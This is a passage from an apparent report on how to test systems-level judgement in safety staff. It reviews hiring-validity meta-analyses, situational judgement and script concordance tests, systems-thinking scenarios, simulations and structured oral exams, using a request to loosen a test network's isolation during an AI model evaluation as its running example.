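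Critics have disputed this decision. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers routinely select on ability without testing it. They ask for degrees and hold interviews in which quick thinkers do well, and people drift towards jobs that suit their ability. If so, current employees have a narrow range of ability even where nobody tested them. He adds that the new estimate combines simple and complex jobs, although ability predicts performance better in complex ones. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that many studies of current employees do show range restriction, and that Sackett and colleagues dismissed it without checking.

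*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites an older comparison in which raw validities were almost the same in studies of applicants (0.23) and current employees (0.21). Such similar figures would be surprising if range restriction were severe in one kind of study and trivial in the other. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) objects to the ranking itself because it compares figures corrected for range restriction with figures that are not.

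The last objection applies to the top of the table. The 0.42 for structured interviews includes a correction for some of the studies with applicants, while the 0.40 for knowledge tests includes no correction, so the 0.02 gap is not a good reason to choose an interview over a knowledge test.

In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, their reply to critics, Sackett and colleagues say they favour correcting whenever researchers have the information to do so. But most published studies don't record how the employer chose the staff. Fine (2025) gives them some support. He compared the same assessment tool among current staff and applicants in two large samples from financial institutions, and found no significant difference in validity. The study appears on an assessment company's website and covers one tool, so it can't settle a dispute about hundreds of studies.

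The dispute is mostly about cognitive ability, where newer data support the lower estimates. *A contemporary look at the relationship between general cognitive ability and job performance* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.22 after corrections. The 1998, 2022 and 2025 estimates for knowledge tests range from 0.30 to 0.48, and an employer would probably make the same decision at either end of that range.

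### What a second test adds

An employer seldom relies on one test. To find out what two tests predict together, one needs the validity of each (*r*₁ and *r*₂) and the correlation between them (*r*₁₂). If the employer weights the two scores in the best way, their combined validity is

*R* = √[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2 *r*₁ *r*₂ *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)]

If a knowledge test has a validity of 0.40, a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, and the two correlate at 0.30, the top of the fraction is 0.1600 + 0.1764 − 0.1008 = 0.2356 and the bottom is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Their ratio is 0.259, and its square root, the combined validity, is about 0.51. Adding the knowledge test to the interview therefore raises validity by 0.09, which is the test's incremental validity. An employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better one about 67 times in 100 using both measures, compared with 64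 using the interview alone.

The 0.30 correlation between the test and the interview is an assumption. If they did not correlate at all, their combined validity would be 0.58. If they correlated at 0.50, about the highest Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of hiring methods, it would be 0.47. The validity of the knowledge test matters even more. If it is 0.21, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for certification tests, and the correlation is 0.30, the combined validity is 0.43, hardly better than the interview alone.

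Knowledge tests and ability tests overlap a good deal. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between them at 0.48, and Cucina and Hayes calculate 0.50 from older data. They conclude that an employer who replaces ability tests with knowledge tests is still testing ability without realising it. Using the 1998 validities, the two tests have a combined validity of 0.58, clearly higher than either test alone, but with the 2022 validities the figure is 0.42, only 0.02 higher than for the knowledge test alone.

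Larger combinations follow the same pattern. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, including structured interviews, integrity tests and ability tests. Removing ability tests lowered the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* also finds that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all.

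The formula also shows when a test of systems-level judgement adds nothing to an existing test. This happens when the new test's validity equals the existing test's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose a new scenario test predicts performance with a validity of 0.20 and correlates at 0.50 with a knowledge test whose validity is 0.40. Since 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, the combined validity stays at 0.40. The scenario test does predict performance, but only through the knowledge it shares with the knowledge test. Designers should therefore report a new test's correlation with a knowledge test alongside its validity.

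### Ordinary work and rare decisions

There is a good case for testing knowledge even when the aim is to assess systems-level judgement. A manager who does not know that two platforms share a pipeline cannot wonder whether oil is flowing the wrong way through it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that job knowledge fully accounts for the link between cognitive ability and performance, which suggests that clever people do better work largely because they have learned more about it. QIC-WD's *Job Knowledge Tests* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, includes in job knowledge the processes and criteria for judgement that a person needs to do the job correctly, as well as facts. An examiner can test these in writing, for instance by asking which conditions must hold before a restart.

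Unreliable supervisor ratings may also make knowledge tests look less predictive than they are. Sackett and colleagues cite an inter-rater reliability of 0.46 for ratings of managers, whose jobs matter most here, and 0.61 for other staff. Cucina and Hayes add that supervisors may not notice how much their staff know. Using older data on ability tests, they find a validity of 0.27 against supervisors' ratings and 0.49 against hands-on tests of the work. Knowledge tests might also show higher validity against hands-on tests.

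The hands-on tests also measured ordinary tasks. In the American army's studies of the 1980s, a soldier would repair a broken radio while a trained observer checked off the steps. Sackett and colleagues regard this as maximum performance, which is what people can do for a short time when they know they are being watched. Typical performance is what they do over months. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the two are so clearly distinct. The distinction matters for systems-level judgement because candidates look for hidden problems during an exam but may not do so in their daily work.

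Ratings also miss consequences that no supervisor sees, and no statistical correction can fix this. Dividing a test's validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability adjusts only for disagreement among supervisors. Suppose two evaluation leads receive the isolation request. One approves it on Tuesday, nothing visible goes wrong, and the results arrive on Friday. The other discovers the second team, waits for the offline licence and delivers on Monday. A supervisor who sees only the delivery dates will rate the first lead higher. If many ratings are like this, a test that scored the second lead higher would have negative validity.

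The hiring figures put only loose limits on how well a knowledge test predicts systems-level judgement. Suppose that such judgement, if it could be measured directly, would correlate at 0.50 with supervisors' ratings (an invented figure). A knowledge test that correlates at 0.40 with the same ratings could then correlate with judgement at anything from −0.59 to 0.99 (0.40 × 0.50 ± √[(1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.50²)]). The extremes are very unlikely. A modest positive correlation is the most reasonable guess, since foresight depends on knowledge, but the hiring figures don't establish it. An employer who quotes 0.40 as the test's validity for rare, system-wide decisions is mistaken, because that figure is the test's correlation with supervisors' ratings.

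### The isolation request as a multiple-choice question

An examiner could turn the isolation request into a question like this one.

*A contractor's tool on an isolated test network has to contact its maker's server once a day to confirm its licence. Which change would expose the network least?*

- A. Allow all outgoing traffic for two days and review the logs afterwards.
- B. Allow outgoing connections to the maker's server only, record them, and set the permission to expire after two days.
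- C. Allow outgoing connections to any address and block all incoming ones.
- D. Encrypt the passwords stored on the network, then allow all traffic for two days.

The question is fair, and the answer is B. Someone who chooses C may believe that blocking incoming connections keeps the model from reaching other people's computers. It doesn't, because the model can start the connection itself. Someone with that mistaken belief should not approve changes to this network, however thoughtful they are in conversation.

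The right answer is much weaker evidence about the candidate. In the full case, a narrower opening with an end time earns one mark out of fourteen, and the candidate has to think of it unaided. Here the candidate only has to recognise it, and someone guessing has a one in four chance of picking it.

B could even be the wrong decision, because the question leaves out the offline licence, the second team and the monitoring staff who would dismiss a warning. A candidate who chose B but was ready to ask about all of this gets the same mark as one who chose B thinking that the firewall setting was the whole problem.

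Adding the missing facts does not help much. If the question mentions a second team that relies on the isolation and offers "tell the second team" as an answer, nearly everyone will choose it, so the question tests careful reading.

The results of a knowledge test can also be out of date by the time the person makes a decision. *Job Knowledge Tests*, an earlier version of the U.S. government personnel office's page, says that such a test shows what applicants know now but not whether they can master new material in time. This limitation matters more for someone who tests AI models, whose tools and networks change every few months, than for someone who will run the same reactor for twenty years.

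It is sensible to use a knowledge test here as a minimum requirement before a more expensive examination. The test's designer should start from the decisions in the job and ask which mistaken beliefs would make a good decision impossible, as the belief behind answer C would. The questions that check for these beliefs need their own pass mark, because with only an overall pass mark of 80 per cent, a candidate could get all of them wrong and still qualify.

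## Written scenarios and tests of systems thinking

The multiple-choice version of the isolation request left out facts that could change the decision. A written scenario can include those facts or leave candidates to think of them, and an employer can still examine a hundred people in a morning. The meaning of the marks depends on how candidates have to answer and how examiners score the answers.

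### Situational judgement tests

A situational judgement test describes a situation at work in a few lines and offers several responses, which candidates rank, rate or choose between. On average, they predict job performance less well than knowledge tests do. The isolation request might look like this:

*You lead the evaluation of an unreleased AI model. A contractor is testing how well it can break into computers, on a network with no internet connection. On Tuesday the contractor's engineer asks you to relax the isolation for two days, because it is breaking a tool the contractor needs. The results are due on Friday. Rank these responses from most to least appropriate.*

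- A. Approve the request and review the logs on Thursday.
- B. Refuse the request.
- C. Find out which connection the tool needs and who else uses the network, then decide.
- D. Pass the request to the head of security and wait for an answer.
- E. Approve only the connection the tool needs, for two days.

No rule determines the correct order of the responses, so the test's designers have to create a scoring key. Usually they ask experienced people to rank the responses independently, drop any item on which the panel disagrees, and use the panel's average ranking for each remaining item. Some designers instead use the answers of an organisation's best-rated staff. With either method, candidates get no marks for identifying a consequence that none of these people would have thought of.

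From 2013 to 2023, the UK allocated new doctors to their first posts partly on a test with ranking items, in which a response earned four marks in its correct place and one fewer for each place it was out. Under this scoring, if the panel's order is C, D, B, E, A, a candidate who answers C, E, B, D, A gets 16 marks out of 20, while one who ranks the responses at random gets 12 on average.

A candidate can score above 16 without reading about the engineer's request. C sounds best because it is the only response that involves finding anything out, and A sounds careless. A candidate who therefore ranks C first and A last, and guesses the order of the other three, will average 17.3.

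Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* In three studies, they took the situations out of existing tests and gave people only the response options. This made no significant difference to scores on between 43 and 71 per cent of the items. Small real differences may have gone undetected, but many of these items evidently tested general ideas about sensible behaviour at work. There were early signs that the situation mattered more when an item tested job knowledge, or when the response options set out rules that applied only in a particular context.

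Examiners can run the same check by giving the responses, without the situation, to a few dozen people and rewriting any item they answer well. They can also print the same responses under two situations with different best answers. E would rank first if the situation included the facts that justify approval in the second version of the isolation request. A candidate who ranks the responses by tone will give the same order both times.

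Coaching can also raise scores without improving judgement. Lievens and colleagues (2012) estimated that coaching raised scores by about half a standard deviation among applicants to medical school in Belgium. Some tests ask candidates to rate each response, for example from 1 to 7, and deduct marks for distance from the experts' average. Candidates can be coached to choose ratings near the middle of the scale on these tests. Suppose the experts' averages are 5.5 for a good response and 2.5 for a bad one. A candidate who rates both 4 loses as many marks as one who correctly tells them apart but rates them 7 and 1, because every one of these ratings is 1.5 from the experts' average.

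The psychologists Michael Cullen, Paul Sackett and Filip Lievens (2006) trained students to exploit this on a test meant for college admissions. Just avoiding the ends of the scale raised scores by more than one standard deviation. In 2011, McDaniel and colleagues proposed correcting for this by rescaling each candidate's ratings so that everyone has the same average and spread before comparing them with the key. A candidate who answers 4 throughout then gains nothing, because those ratings have no spread to rescale.

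Like the multiple-choice question, even a well-built item of this kind reveals the hardest part of the isolation request. Response C mentions that other people may use the network, so test-takers don't have to think of it themselves.

### Script concordance tests

Doctors often have to act on evidence that experienced colleagues would disagree about, and conventional exams avoid such cases because they have no agreed answer. Bernard Charlin, a medical educator in Montreal, and his colleagues developed the script concordance test for these cases around 2000. The candidate reads a short case and a hypothesis or plan, then learns one new fact and rates its effect on the hypothesis or plan from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). Examiners score the answer by comparing it with the distribution of a panel's answers.

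An examiner could use the isolation request by giving candidates the engineer's message and a plan to open the network for two days, only to the tool maker's server. The table lists three new facts and the invented votes of a panel of ten, with the credit for each answer in brackets.

| New fact | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring staff treat outside traffic from this network as a sensor fault | 4 (0.80) | 5 (1.00) | 1 (0.20) | 0 | 0 |
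| The tool's maker also supplies two of your competitors | 0 | 0 | 8 (1.00) | 2 (0.25) | 0 |
| No model will run during the two days | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.17) | 6 (1.00) | 3 (0.50) |

The formula is

credit = number of panel members who gave that answer ÷ number who gave the most popular answer

For the first fact, five members chose −1, so −1 earns 5 ÷ 5 = 1 and −2 earns 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. The examiner adds up the credits for all the questions and usually converts the total to a percentage. A full test has about 60 to 90 questions.

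With only ten people on the panel, one vote can change the best answer. If one member moved from −1 to −2 on the first fact, −2 would earn full credit and −1 would earn 0.80. A larger panel makes this less likely, but it doesn't solve the more serious problem that some panels split between positive and negative answers. Both answers then earn credit, even though the same fact can hardly make a plan both better and worse. Examiners should find out why the members disagreed before using such a question, because someone may have misread it.

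Candidates can also gain marks by avoiding extreme answers. Suppose a candidate sees which way each fact points and answers −2, 0 and +2. These answers earn credits of 0.80, 1.00 and 0.50, an average of 77 per cent. If a coach tells the same candidate never to use the ends of the scale, the answers become −1, 0 and +1 and the score rises to 100 per cent. Answering 0 to everything earns 46 per cent, mostly from the second fact.

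In *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found this weakness in data from a real test. Candidates could raise their scores substantially by avoiding the ends of the scale, and someone who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored most of the candidates who used the scale as intended.

Lubarsky and colleagues (2018), who had worked on script concordance tests for years, checked the midpoint tactic on three other tests. Answering 0 to every question would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the real candidates' average, so the tactic would not have beaten most of them. But it did clearly better than random guessing, and the researchers accepted that it inflates scores. The results probably differ because tests vary in how many questions have 0 as their most popular answer. When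 the researchers cut such questions to below a tenth of one test, the tactic's score fell to two standard deviations below the average.

That change deals with candidates who know nothing, but a candidate who can tell the direction of each fact's effect can still avoid −2 and +2. To prevent this, examiners need about as many questions on which the panel favours −2 or +2 as questions on which it favours −1 or +1. They could also reduce the scale to three points (worse, no change, better), but they would then no longer learn how much weight the candidate gives a fact.

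The main reason to use this format for safety staff is that it tests how candidates weigh facts. A candidate who has read about the monitoring staff's habit must still work out that it removes the warning on which the plan depends, and must treat the competitors as irrelevant. Few other written tests check so directly whether a candidate can tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one. But the examiner supplies the facts, so a good score is weak evidence that the candidate would have looked for them.

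### Abeesee and Lake Urmia

In open-ended tests of systems thinking, candidates write their own analysis. Dugan, Mosyjowski and colleagues, in *Systems thinking assessments in engineering*, reviewed 27 assessments with some connection to engineering. In 19 of them, people perform a task such as answering questions on a case or drawing a diagram. Five record preferences, two rely on people's ratings of themselves, and one measures brain activity while people draw a map of concepts. (One of the 27 belongs to two of these types and another fits none.)

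*Assessing systems thinking* (Grohs, Kirk and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for students of any subject, based on a written case about Abeesee, a fictional village of 50,000 people with long, harsh winters. Fuel is expensive, 38 per cent of residents have gone without heat for at least 30 winter days in two years, and 27 people died last year because of unheated homes. Students describe the problem, say what else they need to know and whom they would involve, and plan how to spend $50,000. They then criticise somebody else's plan, which gives 100 poor households $500 each for home improvements. The test takes 30 to 45 minutes, and raters score the answers on seven qualities, each from 0 to 3.

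| Quality | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|
| Problem identification | Names technical and social or economic aspects, and how they interact |
| Information needs | Asks for several relevant facts of both kinds and connects them |
| Stakeholder awareness | Has officials, experts and residents work on the solution together, repeatedly |
| Goals | Sets short-term and long-term goals of both kinds |
| Unintended consequences | Finds several, with their interactions, both soon and later |
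| Implementation challenges | Finds several of both kinds, and trade-offs between short-term and long-term plans |
| Alignment | Keeps the problem, the goals and the plan consistent, along with the information sought or the challenges foreseen |

Some of these rules guard against fluent but empty answers. A list of stakeholders with no account of what they would do earns 0. The alignment rule is weaker because raters check only whether the parts of an answer fit together. A student who misjudges the village's problem can still get a 3 if their plan is consistent with that mistake.

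The test also asks for "unintended consequences", so it shows whether students can think of some when prompted. *Assessing Systems Thinking Skills in Engineering Education* (Mendoza-Garcia, Goncher-Sevilla and Li, 2025) reports results from 21 first-year engineering students who were given the case and were free to look things up. They still struggled with unintended consequences, on which 13 scored 1, seven scored 2 and one scored 3. Most students found separate problems but did not connect them.

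Three raters scored each answer in that study. Their agreement was 0.65 for unintended consequences and 0.52 for implementation challenges, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One student wrote that people might struggle to decide who should get the grants, and that some could install new heating but not afford it. One rater gave this answer a 3 and the other two gave it a 2. Such disagreement is tolerable when researchers are describing a class, but an employer who rejects someone over a single mark needs better agreement.

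*The Lake Urmia Vignette* introduced a test based on the history of a salt lake in north-west Iran that lost 88 per cent of its area between 1972 and 2014. Students read four paragraphs about drought, dams, farming, deforestation and a growing population, then explain why the lake shrank. Raters turn each answer into a diagram of words and arrows. They count the variables, the causal links between them and the feedback loops, in which a chain of causes leads back to its start. Each count is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 30.

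For example, a student might describe a loop in which people use water from the lake to grow food, more food lets the population grow, and more people then need more water. But the text itself nearly describes a loop, since it mentions that the region gets drier as the lake shrinks and that farms then need more water. A student can therefore get credit for a loop by carefully paraphrasing the text.

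### Writing more, and reading differently

Davis, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Self-Report Assessments and Scenario-Based Assessments of Systems Thinking Competence*, studied what correlates with high scores on these two tests. All participants were taking the same first-year engineering course. In 2017 and 2018, 263 students took the Abeesee test and filled in four questionnaires about themselves, one each on systems thinking (with statements such as "I keep in mind that proposed changes can affect the whole system"), critical thinking, work across disciplines and awareness of context. In 2019, another 155 students took the Lake Urmia test and filled in the critical-thinking questionnaire.

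Students' self-ratings did not correlate significantly with their test scores in either study. In the first study, the four questionnaires correlated with one another but together explained almost none of the variation in any of the seven Abeesee scores. A true correlation of 0.3 would very probably have shown up among 263 people, so any relation must be weak.

Only one of the four questionnaires claims to measure systems thinking, and new students may be poor judges of an ability they have hardly used. The scenario tests could also be measuring something else. But employers have a further reason to avoid questionnaires, because applicants may be able to guess which answers score higher. Dugan and colleagues describe an inventory that gives two points to people who say they like to see how a product functions as part of a system, and one point to those who prefer the alternative statement.

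Students who wrote longer answers to the Lake Urmia scenario scored higher, and length was by far the strongest predictor of the total score. A model that included length, a basic question about feedback and students' ratings of their own mathematics explained 48 per cent of the variation in scores, against 3 per cent without those three. Students may have written more because they saw more connections, but counting variables and links also gives wordy candidates more chances to score. The number of loops depended much less on length. An employer who adapts this method should set a word limit.

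Davis and colleagues also found that the seven Abeesee scores barely correlated with one another. The clearest exception was the pair for unintended consequences and implementation challenges, which raters score partly from the same answer. The weak correlations could mean that the seven scores measure separate skills, or that a single answer measures each skill poorly. Either way, an employer who adds the scores into one mark is assuming that they measure a single ability, and there is little evidence that they do.

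How a scenario presents its facts can also affect how people answer it. In *Investigating student approaches to scenario-based assessments of systems thinking* (2022), 20 mechanical and civil engineering students took both tests a week apart, half of them in each order. Researchers interviewed them after each test about their approach. On Abeesee, which presents its scenario in a single paragraph, the most common approach was to build the whole answer around one aspect. One student concentrated on carbon monoxide poisoning, although 21 of the 27 deaths came from cold. On Lake Urmia, more students based their answers on information in the text. One described this as "a lot more just throwing stuff that I'd read down on paper".

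Only four of the 20 compared the structure of the problems in the two tests without dwelling on the subject matter. The sample is small and people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable, but candidates seem tempted to narrow the problem when a scenario is short, and they can look thorough by copying from it when it is long. An examiner can test for both by giving each candidate one scenario with little detail and one with a lot.

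The study also found that older students did no better than younger ones. Civil engineering students, whose courses put more weight on consulting the public, did no better than mechanical engineering students on stakeholder awareness. With only 20 students, these comparisons prove little. But anyone using such a test to choose experienced staff should first check that experienced staff outscore beginners.

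### Naming connections and weighing them

Thirteen of the assessments in the review by Dugan and colleagues have detailed scoring criteria. Twelve of these give marks for identifying or analysing relationships, ten for identifying the parts of the system, and nine for considering time. Only three explicitly cover feedback, and two cover the people with a stake in the problem. The review sorts the criteria into eight categories, none of which is about deciding which connection matters most. Grohs and colleagues state that they did not intend any fact in the Abeesee case to be more important than another.

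This is reasonable in a classroom, where the teacher wants students to look beyond the technical problem, but it is a serious gap in a test for safety staff. Suppose two candidates write about the isolation request, and examiners give one point for each variable and each causal link, as on the Lake Urmia test.

The first candidate writes that opening the network affects the contractor's workload, the timetable, the committee's confidence, the company's reputation, staff morale and the cost of the project. Counting the network itself, this makes seven variables and six links, for 13 points. The second candidate writes that another team may have switched off a safeguard because it believes the network is sealed, so its own tests could now reach real computers. This makes perhaps four variables and three links, for 7 points. But only the second candidate has found the reason not to approve the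 request that morning.

In *A Comparison of Two Scenario-Based Assessments of Systems Thinking*, Joshi, Davis and colleagues (2022) gave 19 engineering students the Abeesee case and a problem about playground equipment that would generate energy in a developing country. On the playground problem, students list five considerations and describe the most important one. Raters score how many kinds of consideration appear under technology, people and broader context, and they give no extra points for choosing the right one as most important.

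The students took both tests at the start and end of a one-semester course. Their average for stakeholder awareness on Abeesee fell from 1.58 to 1.16, while their average for considering people on the playground problem rose. Joshi and colleagues regard these as the two most similar scores on the two tests. The fall might be due to chance, since it would not pass the usual two-sided significance test. Still, an employer who used one of these tests to judge the course would have reached a different conclusion depending on which test they chose.

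Examiners can test whether candidates recognize which connections matter most while keeping open answers. They can limit candidates to three connections, ask which one they would act on first and what they would do, and compare the choice with those of an expert panel that did not know how the case ended. Part of the score could follow the script concordance formula, so that a choice shared by only a few experts earns partial credit. Examiners should also include a case in which the most alarming connection is harmless, or candidates will learn to name the most alarming one.

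### Threat models as a test

Security engineers already write something similar in threat modelling, where they describe a system, list the ways an attacker could harm it and choose defences. One common method, STRIDE, is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user or altering data. People usually apply the checklist to one component at a time, so they can easily miss harm that arises when several components work together.

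In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling Competency* (2024), Siddhant Joshi, who led the playground comparison, and other researchers tried to score this with two marking guides, one for how well students used STRIDE and one for systems thinking. They applied both guides to threat models from a software engineering course at Purdue University. Students who had learned only STRIDE tended to address threats to single components and discount threats to the whole system, while those who had also learned systems thinking addressed both.

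This was a pilot over three semesters, so the groups may have differed in more than what they learned. The researchers also built the second marking guide around the approach they were recommending, and people would be expected to do better on what they have just learned. The study shows that examiners can distinguish the two kinds of threat in a realistic piece of work, but it gives no evidence on later performance.

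For the isolation request, a threat to a component would be someone stealing a password through the open connection. A threat to the system would be that the connection makes the second team's missing safeguard dangerous, while the monitoring staff dismiss the only warning. An examiner could give candidates a diagram of the network and a list of who relies on what, and ask which two threats they would fix first. The list should include a dozen other facts so that the dangerous combination doesn't stand out.

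### Stocks and flows

Judging system-wide consequences includes anticipating delayed effects, many of which come from accumulation. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills and empties. The stock rises as long as inflow exceeds outflow, even if the inflow is falling.

In one problem of this kind, the monitoring staff have 30 unread alerts at 09.00. They clear 40 an hour, and new alerts arrive as shown in the table. When is the backlog largest?

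| Hour | Alerts arriving | Alerts cleared | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09.00–10.00 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 10.00–11.00 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 11.00–12.00 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 12.00–13.00 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 13.00–14.00 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 14.00–15.00 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 15.00–16.00 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

A candidate would see only the first three columns. The backlog grows until 14.00, because more alerts arrive each hour than the staff can clear, and then stays at 70 until 15.00. A candidate could easily answer noon, the end of the busiest hour, but the backlog is then 40 and still growing. A manager who sent the extra staff home at noon because arrivals had peaked would add to the backlog when it was already at its largest.

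Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman (2000) gave problems like this to graduate students at MIT's business school, many of whom had degrees in science or engineering, and the students did badly. In a later version, people saw a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. More than nine in ten of Sterman's students could identify the minute when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest.

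In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) used experiments to look for the cause of errors in reasoning about accumulation. The errors persisted with simpler displays, familiar settings and more motivation. Many people seem to assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015) are less pessimistic. People in their experiments did better when the problem was presented in words instead of a graph, so part of the difficulty may lie in the presentation.

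Such problems have right answers, so examiners can score them reliably, and they reveal a mistake that general education often fails to correct. In the study by Davis and colleagues, students who answered a basic feedback question correctly also did slightly better on the Lake Urmia scenario, even after allowing for the length of their answers. But candidates can read in the problem what is accumulating, whereas at work they first have to notice that something is accumulating. A few hours of practice may also be enough to solve the written version. Such problems therefore make more sense in a knowledge test or in training than as a measure of judgement.

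### Simulated worlds

In computer simulations, people have to deal with the consequences of their own decisions. The best-known early example is Lohhausen, a fictional town that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues described in a 1983 book. Each of 48 participants governed the town for ten simulated years over several sessions, with almost unlimited power over its factory, housing, taxes and services. The model contained more than 2,000 variables. The only instruction was to look after the town's welfare, so participants had to decide what information to seek and what goals to set.

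Some participants left the town prosperous and others ruined it. The less successful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next, check the effects of their measures less often, and treat each problem separately. Participants' scores on intelligence tests did not predict how well they governed, which led many psychologists to hope that simulations measured an ability that intelligence tests miss.

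Poor measurement explains at least part of that result. Each participant governs Lohhausen only once, and an early mistake affects everything that follows, so one long run resembles a test with a single question. If the goal is vague, researchers also have to decide afterwards what counted as success. Unreliable scores correlate weakly with other measures, including intelligence. Stadler and colleagues (2015) combined several decades of studies of complex problem solving and found an average correlation with intelligence of about 0.43. Newer tests use several short simulations with a few variables each. Their scores are more reliable but also correlate more strongly with intelligence, so making the tests more reliable seems to remove some of what distinguished them from intelligence tests.

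Despite the correlation, a simulation may predict something that an intelligence test does not. In *Beyond IQ* (2011), Danner and colleagues gave 173 employees from various companies two intelligence tests, two simulated decision tasks and tests of unconscious learning. Intelligence was the best predictor of income, social status and education. But performance in the simulations predicted supervisors' ratings even after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

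Employers should look for this kind of incremental validity, and few of the written tests have evidence of it. But this is one study, and it again used supervisors' ratings as its criterion. It also compared the simulations with intelligence tests, so an employer who already uses a knowledge test still doesn't know whether a simulation would add anything.

Control is also more concentrated in a simulated world like Lohhausen than in safety work. Lohhausen's governor controls nearly everything and suffers the effects of every decision, so a careful one can learn from mistakes. The managers of Claymore and Tartan controlled only their own platforms and depended on a valve that belonged to someone else. To test how people decide under those conditions, a designer would have to divide the simulated world among several people, hide each person's safeguards from the others, and let some of the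 damage occur where the person who caused it will never see it.

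## Scenario-based oral examinations

Unlike a written scenario, an oral examination lets the examiner hold facts back until the candidate asks for them. But the examiner also decides what to ask next, how much to help and how good the answer was. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most medical examinations were essays or oral examinations. Thiessen, Fischer and Huwendiek (2019), in *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* (Germany, Austria and Switzerland), describe the resulting judgements as often subjective, arbitrary and impossible to reproduce. Structured oral examinations remove most of the examiner's freedom while keeping the conversation.

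### How the examination runs

Designers first plan what the examination must cover, so that every candidate meets the same mix of problems. For each case they write down the opening facts, the facts to hold back, the exact wording of the follow-up questions, and what weak, adequate and strong answers look like. Examiners practise by marking recorded performances and comparing their marks. With two examiners, a case then runs like this:

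1. One examiner hands over the opening message and asks an open question, such as "What do you do?"
2. The candidate thinks aloud and asks questions. The examiner answers from a fact sheet and, if the sheet has no answer, replies that nobody knows.
3. When the candidate has finished, the examiner goes through the set follow-up questions, in the same order and the same words for everyone.
4. Both examiners mark each part of the answer alone and hand in their marks before they talk to each other.
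5. They discuss any large difference, but the original marks stay on file.

South Africa's College of Physicians examines future specialists in roughly this way, using six set clinical scenarios over a video link (Dawood, Singaram and Cassim, 2026, *An exploratory evaluation of the acceptability of revised physician examinations*). In Austria, doctors take structured orals lasting 40 to 120 minutes in 45 specialist subjects. The format takes a lot of staff time. Ten ten-minute cases with two examiners require more than three examiner-hours per candidate, or about 330 for a hundred candidates.

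Germany still uses the older, unstructured kind of oral examination to certify medical specialists. The examination is a conversation of 30 to 60 minutes, usually with no planned topics, prepared questions or model answers. Thiessen and colleagues cite a 1985 finding that two-thirds of the questions in an unstructured oral tested only factual recall. An employer who examines safety staff this way may be testing only what they know, with worse marking than an ordinary knowledge test.

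Oral boards are also common in safety work. Ships' officers in Britain have to satisfy a government examiner in person before they get their certificates, and US Navy crews face oral boards when they qualify to operate a reactor. An organisation that wants to copy such a board should check whether it uses set cases, written criteria and independent marks, because an oral board may have none of these.

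### Questions that do not give the answer away

In the isolation request scenario, a second team has switched off a safeguard because it believes the test network is sealed. Once the examiner mentions this team, almost any candidate will agree that someone should warn it. The examiner therefore starts with questions that give no hints and becomes more specific only as needed.

| Step | What the examiner asks | What a good answer shows at this point |
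|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You have read the message. What do you do?" | The candidate looks beyond the request without help |
| 2 | "What would you want to know before you decide?" | The candidate knows what to look for when invited to look |
| 3 | "Suppose you say yes. Describe the next two weeks." | The candidate can follow the effects over time |
| 4 | "Who besides the contractor might this affect?" | The candidate can find other people when told to look for them |
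| 5 | "A second team starts tests on this network on Wednesday. What does that change?" | The candidate can work out what a fact implies |
| 6 | "That team has switched off a safeguard because the network is sealed. Should someone tell them?" | The candidate agrees with the examiner |

The examiners record the step at which each point came up. The marking guide for this case allows up to 2 marks for an answer on who relies on the isolation. The examiners could allow both marks up to step 3, at most one at steps 4 and 5, and none at step 6.

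Suppose one candidate answers the first question by saying she can't decide until she knows who else is on the network and what they have been told. Another approves the request with an end time and, at step 4, names "security and maybe legal". At step 5 he says he would let the second team know, and at step 6 he calls the missing safeguard a very serious risk and explains why fluently. Both candidates end up saying that the second team needs a warning, so an examiner who marked only their final positions would give them similar marks. But in ordinary work, without the examiner's prompts, only the first candidate would have found the second team.

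Some candidates agree with whatever the examiner suggests. To catch this, the examiner can add a harmless fact in the same tone, for example that the tool's maker also supplies two competitors, and ask what it changes. The right answer is very little. Other candidates recite a long list of questions, hoping one will uncover something. The examiner can limit them to five questions and ask, after each answer, whether it affects the decision.

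Candidates also learn from the prompts, so one who hears "Who besides the contractor might this affect?" in the first case will probably ask it unaided in the second. Examiners can avoid this by asking the open questions for every case before any of the specific ones. If they don't, they should vary the order of the cases between candidates and expect the first case to be the most informative.

### How consistent the marks are

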